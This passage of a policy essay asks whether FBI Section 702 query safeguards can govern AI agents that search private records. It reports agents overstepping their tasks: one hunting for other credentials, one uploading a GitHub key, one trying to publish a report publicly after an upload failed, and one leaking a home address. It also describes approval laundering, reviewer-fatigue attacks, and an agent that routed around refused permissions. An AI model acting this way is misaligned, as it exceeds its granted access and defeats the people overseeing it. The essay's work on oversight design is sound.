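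The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these judgments, often without seeing the whole system. The 0.8 percent figure is less reassuring for private data, because nobody can undo it when an agent reads an email and passes on what it says.

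### Approval by a second model

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the method. A fast first stage allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If the first stage blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the results of the agent's searches, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

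In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic had also adjusted the first stage using the same 52 cases, so the measured rate may be too low. In most of the misses it examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

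These checks are designed mainly to prevent damage and leaks. In auto mode, Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and searching text run without any check because they can't change anything, so an agent could read every file in a project without asking anyone. The checking model does review shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connections to outside services such as email. In the Marlow Water example, it would receive the words "Ruth Pell out of office March" but not the email about her surgery.

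The check also covers subagents. A subagent receives its task from another agent as if the user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's system therefore compares the task with the user's own request before the handover, and reviews everything the subagent did when it reports back. It can block the handover, but if it finds a problem in the later review, it only attaches a warning to the results.

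### What an agent can reach

Michael and Roesner, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the controls often did less than they appeared to do:

- **Claude's chatbot** offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval and blocked. With "needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by cutting off its access to the tool.
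- **Claude Cowork**, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in old sessions. The researchers found no way to withdraw that access for good except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.
- **ChatGPT** asked for approval of every action that a permission covered when it worked as an ordinary chatbot. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.
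- **Codex**, OpenAI's programming agent, had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.

The ChatGPT case resembles the FBI's participants filter because a user could reach the same mail by a route that skipped the usual prompt. The companies change these products often, so some of the faults may be gone. Academic researchers' designs were no better at letting users withdraw access. Of the 21 that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after giving it.

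### What the logs leave out

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that ten of its 30 agents show users a detailed record of their actions. Another six give only a summary of the agent's reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run by themselves have no documented way to do so. These counts come from public documents, so some companies may have controls they don't describe.

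Web searches by chatbots are easier to follow. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected conversations from more than 600 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, each with a full trace of the searches behind the answers. But someone auditing an agent that searches a company's mail would also need to know what the agent read and who approved it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents' logs usually leave out. A log may show that an agent queried a database but not the text of the query or the data returned. Logs also tend to omit failed attempts, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose a company's policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or got around the rule.

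The paper argues formally that if a rule depends on a fact the log has no field for, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it contains. For example, a company that requires approval before an agent opens personnel files can't check the rule unless its log records approvals. Better logs need not slow agents down much. In the researchers' test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

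The company that supplies the model often can't fill the gap. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so the ten searches about Marlow Water could look unrelated.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much fuller records, covering each action and its results, plans the agent rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. These records would answer most of an auditor's questions, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The log in the example would hold a copy of Ruth Pell's email about her surgery, so the company would have to restrict access to the log and eventually delete it too.

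### Agents that went beyond their task

Anthropic keeps an internal list of incidents in which its agents overstepped. After a login error, one agent searched settings and configuration files for other access keys it could use, without asking. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access key to an internal computing cluster. A third, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. When an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

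In these incidents, the agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them and did more than the requests allowed. Anthropic says no attacker was involved. The search for keys most resembles an improper query, because the agent had a legitimate task but no reason to think the user would let it use credentials meant for something else.

Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without his permission, and a buyer went to his house as a result.

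How often this happens is unknown. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, but flagged sessions are much worse than typical ones. Most of the known cases also came to light because the agent did something visible, such as sending or deleting a file. An agent that only reads a private message leaves much less evidence.

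### Standards and laws

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards body, is working on how agents should prove their identity and authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has identified two gaps, in proving who took an action and in protecting the record from changes. The centre wants logs that agents can't tamper with. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

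The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as evaluating employees. Systems for these uses must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee and stop them. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An ordinary AI office assistant that searches mail would usually fall outside these rules, and the Act exempts systems that serve only national security. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2027 and 2028.

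### Governments and AI search

Intelligence agencies disclose little about how they use language models to search. The yearly statistics on Section 702 count search terms but don't show whether a person or a program wrote them. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models on Section 702 data erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. In *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to add safeguards before AI outpaces the law.

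Government agencies can also buy some information about Americans, such as the locations of their phones, from commercial brokers without a warrant. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), Patel argues that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. Sorting through millions of purchased records used to take many analysts, and an agent could do it for much less money.

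In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over limits on the use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The difference matters because the law permits many searches without a warrant, including, as the FISC reads it, the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. Anthropic's condition could have been stricter than the law, and the government refused to let a supplier impose it.

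The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts on 9 March (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). A judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government on 27 March, and in August a judge again ruled for the company. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not ruled on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive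 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

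## Whether the same rules could govern AI agents

An organisation that lets an AI agent search private records has much the same problem as the FBI. Its staff have good reasons to search some of the records, the store holds far more than they need, and nobody can watch every search. The FBI's violations fell sharply after it tightened its rules, so similar rules might work for agents. That argument depends on five claims:

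1. Approval before a search reduced the FBI's violations.
2. It did so for reasons that also hold for machines.
3. An agent's work divides into units that someone can approve.
4. The approvers can keep up.
5. Violations show in the logs.

### What approval did for the FBI

The evidence for requiring approval is strongest for batch searches. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, NSD has found only two batch searches that failed the query standard since the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch. The evidence for approving searches one at a time is much weaker, because searches that needed no approval failed about as often as those that did. The FBI also prevented many accidental violations by excluding Section 702 data from searches by default.

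This record supports giving AI agents access to private data only when a task needs it, and having someone approve each large job. An agent that turns one request into thousands of searches resembles the FBI's batch tool more than an employee typing a name. There is little reason to expect that approving each search separately would add much.

### What a written reason is worth when a model writes it

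Written reasons made FBI staff think before searching and gave auditors something to check. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any search, including an unjustified one.

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 search requests, 50 of which have no proper basis. When people write the reasons, the approver accepts 95 percent of the good requests and 20 percent of the bad ones, because a bad search is hard to justify convincingly. About 903 good requests and 10 bad ones are approved, so about 1 percent of approved searches are bad. If a model writes the reasons and the bad requests sound as convincing as the good ones, the approver accepts 95 percent of both. About 48 bad requests are then approved, making up 5 percent of approved searches, the same share as among all requests. The percentages are invented, but review leaves the share of bad searches unchanged whenever good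 and bad requests sound equally convincing.

One remedy is to require facts that software can check. To open a patient's record, an agent might have to supply an appointment number, and the database would confirm that the appointment exists. This would stop invented reasons but not irrelevant ones. FBI staff who searched for homicide victims had reasons that software could have confirmed as true, but those reasons didn't justify the searches. Somebody still has to decide in advance which facts justify which searches.

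Section 702's rules require a factual reason before anyone searches the data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, argues that current AI systems probably can't give one without looking at the data first. If so, the existing rules already prevent AI agents from running these searches by themselves. This seems to underrate what agents can do, because a person can supply the facts along with the task, and the results of one proper search can justify the next, as they do for human analysts. The note is more convincing when it says that people often can't explain a particular decision by a machine learning model, since the reason a model writes down for a search may not be why it ran the search.

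Machines have a clear advantage in that software can run a search exactly as approved, while most of the FBI's recent failures were slips in running an approved search. Ordinary software should run the search, because a model could change it while rewriting it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

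Discipline doesn't carry over to AI agents, although an operator who corrects a model can correct every copy at once. Every copy can also share the same mistake. One analyst's wrong idea about campaign donors produced one batch of improper searches. If a model used throughout an agency had the same idea, it could produce such a batch every time someone gave it a similar task.

### What one approval would cover

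Suppose an intelligence analyst's AI agent searches for a foreign target's email address and loads the 8,000 messages it finds into its working memory. The analyst asks which of the target's 400 correspondents seem unhappy in their jobs. The agent ranks them and writes a paragraph about the top-ranked one, an American engineer, but the log records only the search for the foreign target's address.

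Officials have used at least three tests for deciding when a step like this needs extra checks. In 2025 NSD asked whether the FBI's filter ran a search term against the raw data. In 2023 the FISC approved NSA rules under which automatic sorting and labelling are "processing", not queries, unless the software shows information to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it. The 2026 ruling, as newspapers reported it, depended on whether the results had narrowed to one American's messages. The tests give different answers for what an agent might do with the loaded messages:

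| The agent's next step | Does it run a term against the stored data? | Does a person see the result, or does software use it? | Does it narrow to one American? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the messages by topic and shows nothing | No | No | No |
| Shows only the engineer's messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a paragraph about the engineer | No | Yes | Probably |
| Uses the engineer's messages to choose its next search | No | Probably | Unclear |

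NSD's test would not cover any of these steps. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends a version of the 2023 test, which it calls "human observability". It argues that information inside an automated system is inert until people can observe it or its effects, and that legal scrutiny should begin at that point. The FISC worried that software might put an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement. The human observability test covers that case because people can observe the listing.

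The test is harder to apply to an agent, which constantly acts on what it reads. In the earlier example of the late pump order, the agent did not tell the manager about Ruth Pell's surgery, but it used her absence to decide what to search for next. It is unclear whether that counts as affirmative use.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes another weakness of approving actions one at a time, which is that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose a hospital lets an agent list the nurses who swapped shifts and the appointment times at the fertility clinic. Each list seems harmless, but together they could reveal that a particular nurse is a patient there. An approver who saw the requests separately would probably allow both. Approving a whole task is better than approving each search, provided that the approval limits whose information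 the agent may show or act on.

### Whether approvers could keep up

If an organisation's 2,000 employees each gave an agent ten requests a day, and each request took ten searches, the agents would run 200,000 searches a day. That is 27 times the number of search terms for Americans that the FBI reported for all of 2025. Reviewing each day's searches at two minutes apiece would take about 6,700 hours, so the organisation would need about 830 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks.

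Two minutes is not unusually short for a review. TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, quotes a study in which judges took a median of three minutes to review a warrant and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. At three minutes per search, the organisation would need 1,250 reviewers.

At 200,000 searches a day, there would be 2,800 violations a day if 1.4 percent of the searches broke a rule, as at the FBI in the year after the 2024 law. Good software might do better, since it wouldn't mistype terms or forget to get approval. FBI staff lacked adequate facts for only 18 of 9,089 searches, and at that rate this kind of violation would occur about 400 times a day. But the FBI reached these rates only after years of reform. In 2021, 9.4 percent of the searches NSD reviewed failed the query standard, which would mean 18,800 violations a day.

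Human reviewers would also miss many violations. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate reviewers would catch about 380 of the 2,800. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code is in the script.

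A second model could review the searches first. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At those rates, it would stop about 2,320 of the violations and 790 proper searches a day. People would then review about 3,100 blocked searches, which would take 13 reviewers instead of 830. About 480 violations would still get through. The true number could be much higher, because the rates come from a programming agent and an unjustified search is probably harder to recognise than a command that deletes files.

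According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for review. The same report describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A reviewer who sees only a summary may therefore approve a search quite different from the one described.

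Approving types of task would save more work than filtering searches. Reviewing each of the 20,000 daily requests for two minutes would take about 83 people. If the organisation had 400 types of task and spent an hour on each twice a year, one person could approve them all in less than half their working time.

### What the logs would show

Ranking or summarising messages that an agent has already loaded leaves no log entries, even if the database logs every search. Use of the FBI's participants filter also went unlogged.

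Agents often work through a user's account, so the log may list searches under the name of an employee who never saw them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a proposal for logging, real-time monitoring, and agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent took part in an activity. With identifiers, auditors could separate an agent's searches from its user's.

A log would then make some violations easy to find, such as an agent opening 300 records without approval, or reading doctors' notes when its approval covered only appointment dates. But the FBI's search for campaign donors would have looked like any other batch if the log had contained only the search terms. NSD could see the mistake because the analyst had to explain the search, and a model's explanation is weaker evidence. Rules about purpose are therefore hard to audit for an agent, and an organisation should, where possible,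 turn them into limits that software can enforce.

### A design for a hospital

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 employees and the volume of requests described above. The manager of its eye clinic asks an agent to find patients with diabetes who have missed their yearly eye exam and to draft reminder letters. The manager expects about 900 names.

The hospital's records officer has already approved this type of task for 180 days, the longest an FBI approval lasts. The approval covers diagnoses, examination dates and addresses, but not doctors' notes. The officer has to specify which facts put a patient on the list. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the donor search, in which one vague link to foreign influence was used to justify searching for 19,000 people.

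Approval by category fails if the categories are too broad. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so allowing one let in unwanted actions and forbidding one blocked useful ones. A flat ban on private data, however, would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task required. Asking people case by case did not work well, since participants who had written their own rules approved most of the overreaching actions referred to them. The hospital should therefore exclude the notes outright from tasks that don't need them.

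The database enforces these limits by giving the agent a pass that works only for the approved fields, patients and task, and by refusing any other request. This guards against what happened in 12 searches, when FBI staff left off limiters that a lawyer had approved. Instructions to the agent would be a weaker safeguard. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

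In one narrow case, the FBI already separates requesting a search from running it. When a lawyer approves a search solely for evidence of a crime, technical support staff run it and give the results to the employee who requested it. The hospital's database would likewise run the agent's searches and return the results. The agent could get around this if it could reach the same data another way, such as through copies of the notes in staff email.

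The pass also caps the number of people at 1,200. If the search finds more, the agent stops and the records officer reviews the request again. Such a cap would have stopped the FBI's batch of more than 70,000 identifiers in March 2017. The database has to count people across the whole task, or subagents could each stay under the limit. It should also count across each employee's tasks for the day. Some large searches are proper, such as one for everybody who received a faulty drug, so the officer must be able to raise the cap. A cap wouldn't stop an employee from looking up one neighbour, so for single patients the database could require an appointment or referral that links the patient to the employee's clinic.

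Some patients, such as the hospital's own staff, local politicians and people in psychiatric care, need stronger protection. The FBI relies on staff to label sensitive names, and seven searches for news media names went ahead without the label. The hospital can store the label in the patient's record so nobody has to remember it, but it must protect the list of labelled patients from thieves. Almost any list of 900 patients will include a few of these people. The database can leave them out of the agent's results, and a clinic employee with special approval can write the letters to them.

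The hospital has to limit how many requests need a senior doctor's approval. FBI staff labelled 1,075 of the 9,089 searches for Americans as sensitive, some of them under a catch-all for any sensitive matter that headquarters should know about. If 12 percent of the hospital's requests also needed ten minutes each from a senior doctor, the reviews would occupy about 50 doctors full time. The hospital also needs an emergency exception to the approvals, as the FBI has. Hospitals have emergencies every day, so auditors should read every use of the exception.

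The database logs every record it releases, with the task number, the agent's identifier and the employee's name. Unlike the logs that missed the participants filter, these entries don't depend on whether anyone considers a tool to be a search. They don't show what the agent does with a record afterwards, so each letter or summary should list the records used to write it, and auditors can compare that list with the log. If a model leaves a record off the list, the log will still show that the agent received it.

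Auditors read every task that involved a sensitive patient, an emergency or a refused request. Each week they also read 500 of the other tasks, picked at random, which would take about two people at ten minutes per task. Weekly review avoids the long gaps there used to be between NSD's office visits. The random sample matters even if it usually finds little, because auditors who looked only where they had found problems before would miss new kinds of violation. If the auditors used the agent's own model to help them, they might share its mistakes.

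Finally, the hospital sets a stopping rule. If the 500 random tasks contain five or more violations, the database issues no more passes until someone outside the agent's team has found the cause. If the true violation rate is 0.2 percent, the weekly sample will contain one violation on average, and five or more only about once in five years. If the rate is 2 percent, the sample will contain ten on average and trigger the rule in 97 percent of weeks.

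Fixing the stopping rule's number in advance makes it harder to do what the FISC did, which was to keep waiting for the latest remedy to work. The rule would fail if the hospital couldn't manage without the agent, so the hospital needs enough staff who can still do the work by hand. When the court asked the NSA whether it could suspend one of its search practices, the agency argued, roughly, that it couldn't manage without it.

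### Who should approve the agent's work

The records officer in this design works for the hospital, just as the FBI's lawyers work for the FBI. The best argument for relying on internal controls is that the FBI's compliance improved greatly without a judge approving any individual search. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members are private citizens, and its oversight arm concluded in 2023 that Section 702 does not threaten civil liberties as long as the right culture, processes and oversight are in place. Insiders also know their systems and can repair them quickly, as the FBI did when it rebuilt its participants filter within months. Internal controls should be easier to apply to an agent, because a database limit does not depend on an employee's memory or good faith.

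But most of the FBI's problems came to light because NSD, which is outside the bureau, reviewed its searches. A hospital without a similar outside reviewer could mistakenly report excellent compliance.

Supporters of independent approval argue that people who benefit from a search should not authorise it. The FISC's refusal to accept the FBI's procedures in 2018 led to a requirement for written reasons, which the bureau had opposed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* applies constitutional law to AI agents in policing and argues that courts deciding whether such police work is reasonable should consider whether a human is "in the loop" and whether civilians have meaningful oversight. That would give police a reason to build in these checks even where no judge approves an action beforehand.

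No judge could approve 200,000 searches a day, so an outside body would have to approve types of task or the whole system. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends whole-system approval for Section 702 on the grounds that the data cover only a narrow part of an American's life, because the agencies target foreigners for foreign intelligence purposes. Phones and computers can hold records of a person's whole life, and courts have required a separate warrant to search them even when the police had seized them lawfully. A mailbox or a full medical record is closer to a phone than to the Section 702 data. That reasoning therefore supports stricter approval for many AI agents than for the FBI's searches.

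A regulator might also act too early. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems suit products whose developers can say in advance what data they use and why. An agent takes in new data after its release, so a useful regulator would have to inspect the hospital's logs and database limits while the agent was in use. *Governing AI Agents* describes a proposal to give outside auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. Auditors looking for improper searches would probably learn more from the database logs.

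Others want to limit what governments collect and what agents can reach. Labels, logs and approvers have all failed at some point in the Section 702 record, and none of them is needed for data that was never collected or connected to an agent. When NSA analysts kept searching upstream data for Americans despite a ban, the agency stopped collecting the riskiest messages. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* (2026) suggests that the government's AI tools change what is at stake in the dispute over warrants for individual queries. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) asks Congress to stop the government from getting Americans' data without a warrant through purchases from data brokers and incidental collection. If an agent can read a whole store of data and answer questions about it, rules on individual searches protect people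 less, and the size of the store matters more.

Cutting off an agent's access to data can make it less useful. A hospital must keep medical records, and an AI assistant for doctors is of little help if it can't read them. But an agent that writes reminder letters doesn't need psychiatric notes, so the hospital loses nothing by leaving them disconnected. For data that a task does need, the hospital would still have to rely on enforced limits, preferably with someone outside the hospital reading the logs.

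### Why a hospital is not the FBI

Surveillance law is strict partly because the state can use what it learns to put people in prison. The Fourth Amendment generally restrains the government, not private organisations. A hospital or company that searches its own records is using data it already holds for its work, and patients expect staff to read their files. Requiring FBI-style approvals for these searches might slow ordinary work and give people little extra protection. Surveillance rules also deal mainly with reading, but an agent can send, change or delete things, so the rules would cover only part of what can go wrong.

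Private organisations have less power than governments, but they can still expose people who never agreed to a search. A manager who connects a mailbox to an agent does so without asking the people whose messages are in it. Ruth Pell told the personnel office, not the manager's agent, about her surgery. She is in a similar position to an American whose emails the government collects while targeting a foreigner. The exposure could harm her whether a public or private organisation was responsible.

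The government can also obtain private data that people have shared with a company, often without a warrant, under the US Supreme Court's "third party doctrine". *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* argues that the court's rules have dramatically reduced what the Fourth Amendment can do. An agent that summarizes everything a company knows about a customer creates a new document that investigators could ask for. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, offers no guidance on such questions. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that it never mentions the Fourth Amendment.

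In one respect, a hospital could oversee an AI agent's searches better than the FBI can oversee its own. The FBI has to keep its searches secret from the people it searches for, so only officials can check them. A hospital could show patients which of their records an agent opened and for what task. A patient who had never visited the eye clinic would quickly notice if an agent had opened their records for that clinic.
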